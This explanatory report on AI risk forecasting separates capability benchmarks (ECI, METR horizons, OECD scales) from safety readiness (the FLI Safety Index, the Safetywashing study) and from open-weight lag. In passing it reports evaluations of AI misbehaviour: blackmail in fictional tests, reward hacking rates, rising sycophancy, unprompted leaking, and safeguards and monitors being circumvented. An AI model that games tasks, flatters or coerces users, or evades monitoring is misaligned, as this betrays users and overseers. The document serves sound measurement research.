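# Separating capability, safety readiness and open-weight diffusion in AI forecasting

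## The three measures and the question of combining them

AI risk assessors and forecasters try to establish what AI systems can do, how dangerous they are and how both will change. They follow three measures. *Capability progress* is the change over time in what the best AI systems can do in tests. *Safety readiness* is how adequate the protections of developers, governments and society are for current and upcoming capabilities. *Open-weight diffusion* is the spread of a capability through models that anyone can download. Public institutes, companies and campaigning organisations publish figures on all three. Some report each measure on its own scale, and others combine several into one number.

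Whether the three measures are reported separately or combined matters to anyone who has to act on them. Suppose an adviser tells a minister that "AI risk rose 5% this quarter". Developers could have released more capable models, companies could have weakened their protections, or somebody could have put a strong model online for anyone to download. The minister cannot tell which from the number, and what she should do depends on it. She can respond to a jump in capability with more testing and with warnings to the people who defend computer networks. If companies drop protections, she can put pressure on them or legislate. A published model is harder to deal with because nobody can recall it (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), so she would have to prepare for its misuse.

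The 5% is fictional, but all of these changes had happened by the summer of 2026. In an exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to completing a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours (The Decoder, *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached agreed danger limits. In June, a downloadable model, GLM-5.2, came out with cyberattack skills that the best private models had reached only months earlier.

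The nearest real counterpart to the minister's figure comes from Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China. Its monitoring platform tracks models from 15 developers and calculates a Risk Index for each of four domains. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a summary of the platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, gives the rise over a year in the index's "cumulative maximum", the highest value any model has reached so far: 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biological risks, 17% in chemical risks and 50% in loss of control. A cumulative maximum cannot fall, so it did not show that the index values of several model families, including DeepSeek and Qwen, spiked in three of the domains and then came down.

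To find out why the index rose, a reader has to turn to the Capability Score and the Safety Score that Concordia AI publishes beside it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, scored far higher on capability than other models and about the same on safety. That is a usable explanation, and it came from the components. (Concordia AI has since launched a second version of the platform, on 19 July 2026, as it announced in its newsletter *AI Safety in China*.)

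### Terms and units

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that its developer sets by training it on data. The *frontier* is the most capable models in existence at a given date. The developer of a *closed model* keeps the weights private and sells access to the model, usually over the internet. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. AISI reserves the term "open-source" for models whose developers also release the code and training data. The weights alone are enough for misuse, though, because anyone who has them can run the model on a private machine and remove the refusals its developer trained into it.

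*Safeguards* are technical measures against the misuse of a deployed model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests and monitoring what users ask. They are one part of safety readiness, which also includes company policy, government capacity and the ability of the rest of society to absorb a shock. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. A *combined index* is a single number calculated or judged from several measures. *Separate reporting* means publishing each measure on its own scale without combining them.

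| Measure | Natural unit | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Capability progress | A test score, or the length of task a model can complete | A model |
| Safety readiness | Adequacy relative to a stated threat | An institution or a society |
| Open-weight diffusion | Months of lag behind closed models | The whole supply of models |

Capability is the easiest of the three to measure. For example, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures the length of cyber tasks by the time a human expert would need, and finds that the length models could complete on their own rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025.

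Readiness has no such unit, because whether a protection is adequate depends on the threat. A filter that stops a curious teenager may do nothing against a state-funded team. A precaution that sufficed for last year's model may be too weak for this year's, so readiness can fall even while every protection stays in place. Assessors therefore tend to rely on judgement. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has reviewers give companies letter grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first in the institute's summer index with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Company grades don't measure other kinds of readiness, such as whether a country's hospitals could keep working through an AI-assisted cyberattack.

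The usual measure of diffusion is the *open-weight lag*, the time between a closed model reaching a capability level and an open-weight model reaching it. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on the AI Security Institute's (AISI) set of 70 cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026, so the lag on that test is about four months. Across all its cyber tests, AISI puts the lag of recent open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lag compares the dates of two models and describes what is available in the world, so one developer can change it for everyone overnight by publishing a model.

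### Assessing the present and forecasting

An assessment describes conditions at the time of the test, so evidence can settle it immediately. A *forecast* is a claim about a later date, preferably with a probability, and nobody can score it until that date arrives. AISI makes this distinction in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which it warns "should not be read as a forecast".

Bengio and colleagues discuss current capabilities and capabilities by 2030 in neighbouring sections. For 2030 they use four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The OECD considers all four plausible. If progress stalls, AI systems in 2030 still need people to prompt them in detail and check their work. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and work as a remote employee would. The report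 also includes numerical forecasts. In a pilot study, researchers asked how likely it was that AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median answer of experts in AI forecasting was 20%. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction, put it at 8%.

These are forecasts of capability. The same report's chapter on risk management has sections on safeguards, open-weight models and societal resilience, but none on what they will look like in 2030. This gap matters because forecasting harm takes more than forecasting capability. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes the report as saying that the social impact of a given level of capability "also depends on how and where systems are deployed". A forecast only of what the best model will be able to do in 2028 leaves open who will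 be able to run it and what protections will be in place.

A forecaster who wants to predict danger therefore needs a view on all three measures. Like the assessor, she can ask a separate question about each or a single question about a total. If she asks about a total, somebody must fix its formula before the forecast and keep it unchanged until the forecast date, even though the tests behind it may become outdated in the meantime. Her forecast of the total may also be right even if she was wrong about every measure, because the errors may offset one another.

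### How institutions report now

Reports differ on whether they combine the three measures. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* is a clear example of separate reporting, with no overall total. AISI published it in December 2025 as its first public overview of two years of testing, drawing on work with more than 30 systems. It begins with sections on AI agents and on capabilities in chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. A separate section on safeguards mainly measures the expert time needed to get round a model's protections, which AISI's testers managed with every system they tried. Sections on loss of control and societal impacts follow, and then one on open-source models, which gives their lag in months.

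AISI estimated the lag at four months on a general index of benchmark scores and eight months on a measure of task length. One possible reason it gave for the difference is that developers who trail the leaders may tune their models more heavily for well-known benchmarks.

The divisions overlap somewhat. The section on safeguards has a passage on open-weight models because people can remove the protections from those models so easily. Still, the arrangement suits a report with several kinds of reader. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), AISI's findings help developers strengthen their safeguards and also go to national security partners. People who defend networks need to know the open-weight lag, which is of little use to a company that wants to repair a filter.

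The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the work of more than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues organised it around three questions: what general-purpose AI can do and how that might change, what risks it poses, and what can be done about them. Its executive summary contains no overall score. AISI also keeps the measures apart, but the two groups differ on where diffusion belongs. AISI treats open models as a matter of supply and measures how far behind they are, while Bengio and colleagues discuss them in the risk management chapter, between technical safeguards and societal resilience, as a case in which the usual protections are hard to apply.

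AISI and Yoshua Bengio agree that capability and readiness move at different speeds. In October 2026, AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that rapid capability progress had outpaced several of the practices for managing risk. Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international report, had made a similar complaint in February in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Comparing capability with readiness requires measuring each separately.

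The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, gives a finer breakdown, with a separate result for each test. For Gemini 4 Neon, a closed Google DeepMind model with a report dated November 2026, the figures include 5.7% on chemical misuse, 6.2% on biological misuse and 8.0% on reward hacking. These percentages measure different things. The misuse figures are the chance that an attack breaks the safeguards within one attempt, while the reward hacking figure is the share of runs in which the model cheated at an ordinary task.

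Other organisations do publish headline figures, which differ in what they combine. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, but all of them test capability. The Future of Life Institute's overall grade likewise covers only readiness. That grade can still mislead a hurried reader, because Anthropic has a C+ overall but no company scores above C- on existential safety, the domain that concerns catastrophic loss of control. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, runs a dashboard with separate rankings for text, vision and risk. The risk ranking uses a Risk Index, which averages six tests of hazardous behaviour into a score from 0 to 100, where lower is safer (*AI Safety Newsletter #66*).

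All of these are totals within one kind of measure, and few people object to them in principle. The dispute is over numbers that combine different kinds. Concordia AI comes close to producing such a number when it looks for the riskiest models among those with high capability and low safety. The AI Safety Clock does produce one, expressing the overall danger as minutes to midnight.

### The two positions

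Those who favour separate reporting argue that the three figures measure different things. To add them up, somebody has to decide how many months of lag equal one letter grade, and no measurement can settle that. They also object to *compensation*, in which a good score on one measure cancels a bad score on another. If three companies improve their safeguards in the same quarter in which a dangerous capability becomes free to download, the total may not change, and the minister will hear that nothing happened. They would rather give her all three numbers and let her weigh them openly.

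Those who favour a combined index argue that a minister has a few minutes for the subject and will form an overall impression whether or not anyone gives her a number. If experts don't weigh the measures against one another, she or a newspaper will, with less knowledge and no written method. They also argue that danger depends on how the measures combine. A very capable model with strong protections may be tolerable, and so may a weak model that anyone can download, but a capable, unprotected model that anyone can download is more dangerous, and a reader of three separate charts can easily miss that combination. The public can also follow a single number from one quarter to the next, and its publisher can still print the component scores, as the Future of Life Institute does with its grades for each domain.

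## How capability progress is measured

Researchers have done more to combine tests into a single number for capability than for readiness or diffusion. The two widely used headline figures are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own. The OECD instead keeps a separate scale for each of nine abilities.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

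A single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over several years. At first nearly every model fails it, and later the best models all score close to 100%, so the test can no longer distinguish between them. Researchers call this saturation, and Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks usually reach it in one to three years. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may therefore have no useful test in common.

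Epoch AI works around this by linking benchmarks through models with scores on more than one. If a 2024 model has scores on both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one, the two scores indicate how much harder the new one is. The method, Item Response Theory, comes from education, where examiners use it to compare pupils who sat different exams. Epoch AI compares it to chess, where players and puzzles can be rated on the same scale. In mid-2026 the index drew on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

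The method gives each model one number, its ability (C). It gives each benchmark two: a difficulty (D), on the same scale as ability, and a slope (α), which sets how quickly scores climb as ability passes difficulty. A logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, connects them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. As its ability rises further, the expected score climbs and then flattens near 100%.

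In an example with invented values, benchmark A has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, and benchmark B has a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.2. A model with an ability of 150 is ten points above A's difficulty, so its expected score on A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. It is ten points below B's difficulty, so its expected score on B is 1 / (1 + e^2), or 12%. If its successor has an ability of 160, the expected score rises to 88% on A and 50% on B. The same gain in ability adds 15 percentage points on A and 38 on B, so raw score gains aren't directly comparable across benchmarks.

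Epoch AI starts with only the scores, so it does this calculation in reverse, finding the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. Suppose a third model scores 88% on A and 12% on B. The score on A implies an ability of 160, and the score on B implies 150. If the two tests are equally noisy, the best fit is about 152, closer to B's estimate because B's steeper curve gives a more precise measure of ability. This model is good at one thing and poor at another, but it gets the same ability score as a model with more even skills.

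The calculation does not use a model's release date, its developer or the computing power used to train it. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to be included. Its published ECI is an average of the plausible values, given with a 90% interval. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model that scores 160 is therefore half as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

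The index ranks models from Google DeepMind, which also funded the paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Members of Google DeepMind's safety team worked on the paper with Epoch AI. Epoch AI holds all rights to the index and publishes the code, so outsiders can rerun the calculation.

### The current score and yearly rate

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), up from GPT-4's 126 in March 2023. Newer models have come out since and may have beaten that record. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has since taken first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The two indices use different scales, so that score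 can't be converted into an ECI value.

The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Epoch AI puts the rate at 6 points a year for models that don't reason step by step. Epoch AI earlier split the data by date instead, and estimated about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, so the recent rate is similar under either method. The best score rose by 17 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later, or about 16 a year, so these figures show no sign of a slowdown.

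The index's trend over time is more reliable than its ranking of models at any moment. In the summer of 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7, Claude Opus 5 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol 161.1. Each score had an interval about six points wide, which was too wide to determine which of the four was best. Scores also change when Epoch AI adds results and repeats the fit. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 in one Epoch AI table and 152.6 in a later one, a difference equal to about two months of progress at the frontier.

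### METR's time horizon

METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time skilled people need. It collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and determines how long each takes those people. It then has a model attempt the same tasks. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to that decline, using the logarithm of the human time as the measure of difficulty. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

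A five-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person five hours, though the model may finish them in minutes. It doesn't imply that the model could take over five hours of somebody's job, since real work is usually messier than a test task and an employer may want a success rate well above 50%. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

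| Model | Release | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | about 12 hours |

The first four horizons come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. Two months later METR corrected its method, and the values for recent models fell by up to 20%. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon.

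The figure has become hard to estimate for the best models because the suite contains too few tasks that they fail. To find the 50% point, METR needs both shorter tasks that the model mostly completes and longer ones that it mostly fails. When a model completes nearly every task, the 50% point lies at or beyond the edge of the data, and a handful of results or a small change in the fitting method can move it by hours. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its result for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, was "at least 16 hours".

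Longer tasks would help, but calibrating them takes a lot of human work. METR can't know that a task takes a month until somebody has done it, and one person's time is a weak estimate. Until METR has such tasks, its horizon for the best models is a lower bound and can't be used to tell whether progress beyond that bound is speeding up.

### Whether one ability explains the scores

Combining several measures makes sense if they measure the same thing, and benchmark scores appear to do so, at least roughly. A model that does well on mathematics usually does well on coding and science questions too, and newer models tend to improve on all of them together. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test because both are meant to capture a broad ability that helps with many tasks.

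Outside evidence gives the index some support. When Epoch AI launched it, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, that implies a doubling about every 4.3 months, very close to the AI Security Institute's estimate of 4.2. METR counts successes on its own tasks without using the index, so the match suggests that the index tracks something beyond its own benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also used its ability scores to estimate how fast AI algorithms improve, and the results agreed with earlier work.

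Both measures also sped up in 2024, METR's by 40% in October. This agreement is weaker evidence because the two could share a bias. Researchers wrote many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step problems around the time reasoning models arrived, and METR's longer tasks require the same skills. Tests that suit the newest models would make them look further ahead on both measures, even if their other abilities were improving at the old pace.

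The correlation may not last. Developers train today's leading models on similar data with similar methods and compete on the same tests. If a company trained a model heavily for one field, its scores in that field could stop predicting its scores in others. Epoch AI accepts that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field.

Some unevenness is already visible. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have the same ECI, but in METR's January table Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon about 50% longer. Some of that gap may be noise, but a buyer who needs an AI system for long programming jobs would want to know about it, and the ECI doesn't show it.

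Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside its general one. All of them use the general scale, so a model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does mathematics as well as a typical model with a general score of 160. The cyber index draws on many benchmarks that the general index leaves out. Network defenders should therefore look at the cyber index first, since a rise in general capability is only indirect evidence of cybersecurity skill.

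The AI Security Institute suspects that trailing developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which can also inflate an ECI score. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do more of this tuning. If they do, lags calculated from the ECI may be too short, including Epoch AI's average of about four months since January 2026.

### The missing unit

Even if one underlying ability exists, it may not be measurable in equal steps. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness has a similar limitation because it ranks minerals by which can scratch which. Topaz is 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10. The order is correct, but corundum is only about twice as hard as topaz, while diamond is several times as hard as corundum. A graph of Mohs points would therefore be misleading about how much harder each mineral is than the last.

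Epoch AI presents its scale as measuring the distances between models as well as their order. In theory, it writes, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This depends on the method's assumption that scores on every benchmark, from chess puzzles to research mathematics, follow an S-shaped logistic curve that varies only in position and steepness. A differently shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and leave the models in nearly the same order, but with different distances between them. There are only a few dozen benchmarks, and many models have been tested on only some of them, so there is too little data to show which curve is right.

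The objection also applies to METR's horizon. Hours are a real unit of task length, but nobody has shown that ability grows in proportion to task length. The upgrade from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 added 5 points on the ECI, a little over four months of progress at the usual rate, while METR's horizon rose from about five hours to about twelve. If an extra hour always stood for the same amount of ability, this one upgrade would have added more ability than all AI research before it. Few people who used both models would accept that. On a logarithmic scale the upgrade is a little over one doubling and looks ordinary, but choosing that scale is also a judgement.

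The order of models' scores is enough to show which of two models is more capable, or in which month an open-weight model passed a score set by a closed one. Claims that progress has doubled in speed, or that one upgrade was twice as big as another, also depend on the size of the gaps between scores, so they are less certain. A sharp change in the ECI trend is still worth investigating, because it means that either the models or the tests have changed.

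### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD AI Capability Indicators rate AI on nine separate scales instead of using a general unit: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels that differ in kind. On the language scale, for example, keyword search is at level 1, a level 3 system reliably understands and produces correct meanings, and a level 5 system could learn any language on the fly from a small amount of data.

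The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* gives the reasons for this design. Policy makers find benchmark results hard to interpret, and AI abilities advance unevenly, so an official who wants to know which jobs or school subjects AI will affect needs to see each ability separately. Human abilities also change slowly, which should keep the scales useful after individual benchmarks have saturated. A rating is the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably. It describes the state of the art in general, so a particular system may fall short of it.

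The ratings rely heavily on expert judgement because, although thousands of language tests exist, there are few good ones for social interaction or creativity. The OECD worked with a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists, and 25 researchers reviewed the result. The experts' November 2024 ratings put the best language models at about level 3 for language and ChatGPT 4o at level 2 for social interaction. In problem solving, language models could take on problems phrased in everyday words, a level 3 skill, but they were closer to level 1 in the kinds of problem they could solve, a difference that a single score would have hidden.

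Separate scales still combine different abilities into a single rating. The social interaction scale covers seven dimensions, and it places both ChatGPT 4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO at level 2 despite their very different strengths. According to the OECD, ChatGPT 4o has a strong social memory but no body or sense of identity, while AIBO has a body and a basic identity but is worse at solving social problems.

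The OECD's method is also slow to reflect new models. The OECD planned the first update to its 2024 ratings for the beginning of 2026. Between November 2024 and September 2026, the highest ECI score rose from 137 to 167. The OECD's descriptions of the levels remain useful, but the 2024 ratings should not be taken to describe current models. The ECI is much better for following change over months because Epoch AI can add a model as soon as enough benchmark scores are available.

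The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level AI. Under that rule, a system with excellent language skills would still fall short if it handled physical objects poorly. The ECI has no such requirement and doesn't test physical skill, so a model's score can keep rising no matter how poorly it handles objects.

### What capability scores leave out

A capability score measures a model's performance under test conditions, but some users may never get access to that model. *Claude Fable and Mythos trim the verbiage* reports that Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.1 generally available but offers Claude Mythos 5.1, a version with fewer safeguards, only through trusted access programmes for cybersecurity and life-sciences work. Judging what the public can do with AI therefore requires knowing which version produced a score and who can use it.

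A capability score also does not measure how well a model is safeguarded. A developer can tighten or drop a model's safeguards without changing its ECI.

Whether an ability leads to harm depends on who uses it and how others respond. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, and that OpenAI has limited the model to approved security customers. The model's capability score would be the same whether Firefox's developers got the list first and could repair the browser, or criminals got it first and could attack its users.

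## What safety readiness includes and whether it rises with capability

Safety readiness has four parts: the model's behaviour, its safeguards, the developer's governance and society's defences. One can improve while another gets worse. For example, a company may publish better rules while its newest model flatters users more than earlier ones did.

*The model's own behaviour* is what it does when nobody is trying to misuse it. To test for harm that no user asked for, researchers may give a model the chance to blackmail somebody in a fictional scenario and count how often it does so. *Safeguards* deal with harm that a user asks for. They include refusal training, monitoring, and bans for people who keep trying. *The developer's governance* covers who can stop a release, which test results trigger stronger protections, and whether employees can report a problem without losing their jobs. *Society's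 defences* lie outside the company. They include software firms that repair flaws quickly and public services that can keep running after an attack.

The parts of safety readiness overlap a little, since the same training can make a model more honest and more inclined to refuse, but one part can fail while the others work. A model that never misbehaves on its own can still help a criminal who gets past its filter. Even a perfect filter on users' requests doesn't stop a model from leaking documents unprompted.

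Society's defences matter because protections on models won't hold everywhere forever. The cost of building a system of a given ability has fallen quickly, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) expects it to become harder to ensure that every such system has good safeguards. Safeguards are also much easier to remove once a developer publishes a model's weights. Strong protections on the leading models can still give defenders time. AISI calls the time between defenders learning of a capability and malicious users being able to use it in practice an *adaptation buffer*. Testing a filter gives some idea of how long the buffer might last, but doesn't show what anyone has done to prepare during it.

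### Why an unchanged score can mean less protection

AISI's biology tests show how a protection can become inadequate without changing. In 2022 the best models scored about 40% below biologists with PhDs on its open-ended questions, and by 2025 they scored up to 60% above them. Suppose a filter takes an expert seven hours to defeat in both years. The attacker would have got worse advice than a biologist could give in 2022, but better advice in 2025. The filter's score would be the same, but more people would now think defeating it was worth seven hours of work.

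New capabilities can also weaken safeguards. Many developers use a second, smaller AI model to monitor the main one. AISI warns that if they upgrade the main model but not the monitor, the new system may be easier to attack than the old one.

Readiness can fall even when a safeguard's score rises, if capability rises faster. A useful report would therefore give both the safeguard's strength and the capability of the model it protects.

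Anthropic's overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) was C+ in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions. Over roughly the same period, its models' best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by more than 12 points. The Safety Index's reviewers grade against absolute standards. If they kept those standards fixed, practices of about the same quality now have to cover much more capable models. If they raised the standards without saying so, Anthropic's practices improved even though its grade didn't.

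### How the AI Safety Index works

The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, which it groups into six domains:

- *Risk assessment* (6 indicators) asks whether a company tests its flagship models for dangerous abilities and lets outsiders test them too.
- *Current harms* (9) covers results on safety benchmarks, user privacy, past incidents and military use.
- *Safety frameworks* (4) concerns a company's published plan for what it will do if a model becomes dangerous.
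- *Existential safety* (4) looks at strategy and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- *Governance and accountability* (4) covers legal structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- *Information sharing* (10) includes technical disclosure, voluntary commitments and lobbying.

Most of this is about the developer's governance. The model's behaviour and safeguards come mainly under the current harms domain, with some overlap in other domains. No domain covers society's defences, as one would expect in an index of companies.

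The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a company survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai answered the survey. Seven independent experts then each gave letter grades in the domains they knew, and could weigh the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score.

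| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
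| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

On the American scale the index uses, a C+ is worth 2.3 and a B- is worth 2.7. The table's overall grades appear to be always rounded down, so Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, although the index's text gives OpenAI a C+ in one place. Small differences between overall letter grades therefore carry little information. The gap between the top three companies and the bottom three is much harder to attribute to rounding.

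### What the overall grade hides

Anthropic's overall grade of C+ includes a D+ for existential safety. The institute weights its six domains equally, so a high grade in one can offset a low grade in another. Anthropic's B+ for information sharing (3.3) and its D+ for existential safety (1.3) average 2.3, which is a C+. Openness about a model's instructions has therefore made up for the lack of a convincing plan to control future models.

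A stricter rule would cap a company's overall grade at its lowest domain grade. Anthropic and OpenAI would then get a D+, Google DeepMind would get a D, and the other six would fail, compared with three now. This rule has faults too, since it would give Meta the same grade as Mistral even though Meta did better in every other domain. The choice between the two rules depends on whether good disclosure can compensate for poor control, which the evidence about companies can't settle.

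Companies with similar total scores can also have different weaknesses. Z.ai scored 0.88 and xAI 0.65. xAI has a published safety framework and Z.ai doesn't, and the reviewers graded xAI higher in that category. On current harms, they gave Z.ai a C- and xAI a failing grade, citing reports of abusive sexual imagery made with its chatbot Grok. A regulator would want a written plan from Z.ai, while xAI would need to show a working safeguard.

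The averages also hide disagreement among the reviewers, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, but some of it shows in their comments. Some reviewers marked down DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral for disclosing so little about governance that there was almost nothing to evaluate, while others gave the companies some credit because nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower there.

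### Stated policy and actual practice

A grade for a company's stated practices does not show whether the company follows them. The institute relies mainly on public information and can't independently verify companies' claims, so it has to assume that official reports are true. It could not assess some important protections at all. For example, the index leaves out spending on protecting model weights from theft because companies rarely disclose it.

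On whistleblowing, the reviewers could compare companies' policies with their records. They thought Meta's policy was reasonable on paper but marked the company down because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and had suppressed dissent in other cases. They also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba didn't match their policies.

External testing has the same problem to a lesser degree. OpenAI leads the risk assessment domain, partly because it works with a range of outside testers. But it told the institute that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". However good the tests were, they came too late to protect anyone from harm the model might have caused during that internal use. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial to measure how much its flagship model helps people cause harm.

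Policies can also change after a company has received credit for them. The reviewers judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed, but one of them said the company's retreat from a unilateral pause had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said they support slowing or pausing development, but only if their rivals in several countries, including China, stop at the same time in a way outsiders can verify. The companies haven't specified what would trigger such a pause or who would judge it.

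Grades can also understate a company's safety readiness. In China, binding rules and official standards cover much of what voluntary commitments cover in the United States, so a Chinese company may have less reason to publish its own commitments. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to correct for this. Even so, a low grade for a company that publishes little partly reflects its lack of disclosure.

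### The Safetywashing study

The index's current harms domain uses four collections of safety benchmarks, which test the model itself. But a more capable model may do better on a safety benchmark just because it is better at tests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigated how often this happens. The title refers to presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety.

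They needed a single capability score for each model, and calculated it from 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They first put the results of each benchmark on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. With just two positively correlated benchmarks, the weights would both be about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on both would score 1.41, and a model one above on the first and one below on the second would score 0. In formal terms, if B is the table of standardised results and PC₁ is the list of weights, then

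capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

For 26 chat models, this one score captured about 71% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks. The largest models from early 2024, such as Llama-3 70B, scored between 4 and 5, while the very small Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.6.

Finally, Ren and colleagues correlated each safety benchmark with the capability score. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares the models' rankings on the two measures. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They flipped safety benchmark scores where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

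| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Hard science questions, for research on supervising AI | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Social bias | Three benchmarks | −0.37 to 0.33 |
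| Resisting attacks on safeguards | Three benchmarks | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Ethical conduct in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP, three subjects | −0.88 to −0.81 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied were closely correlated with capability. More capable models did better on ETHICS, which tests whether a model knows what is right, but worse on MACHIAVELLI and Sycophancy, which test how it behaves. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without measuring how scores relate to capability, because plausible arguments about what a benchmark tests had often turned out wrong.

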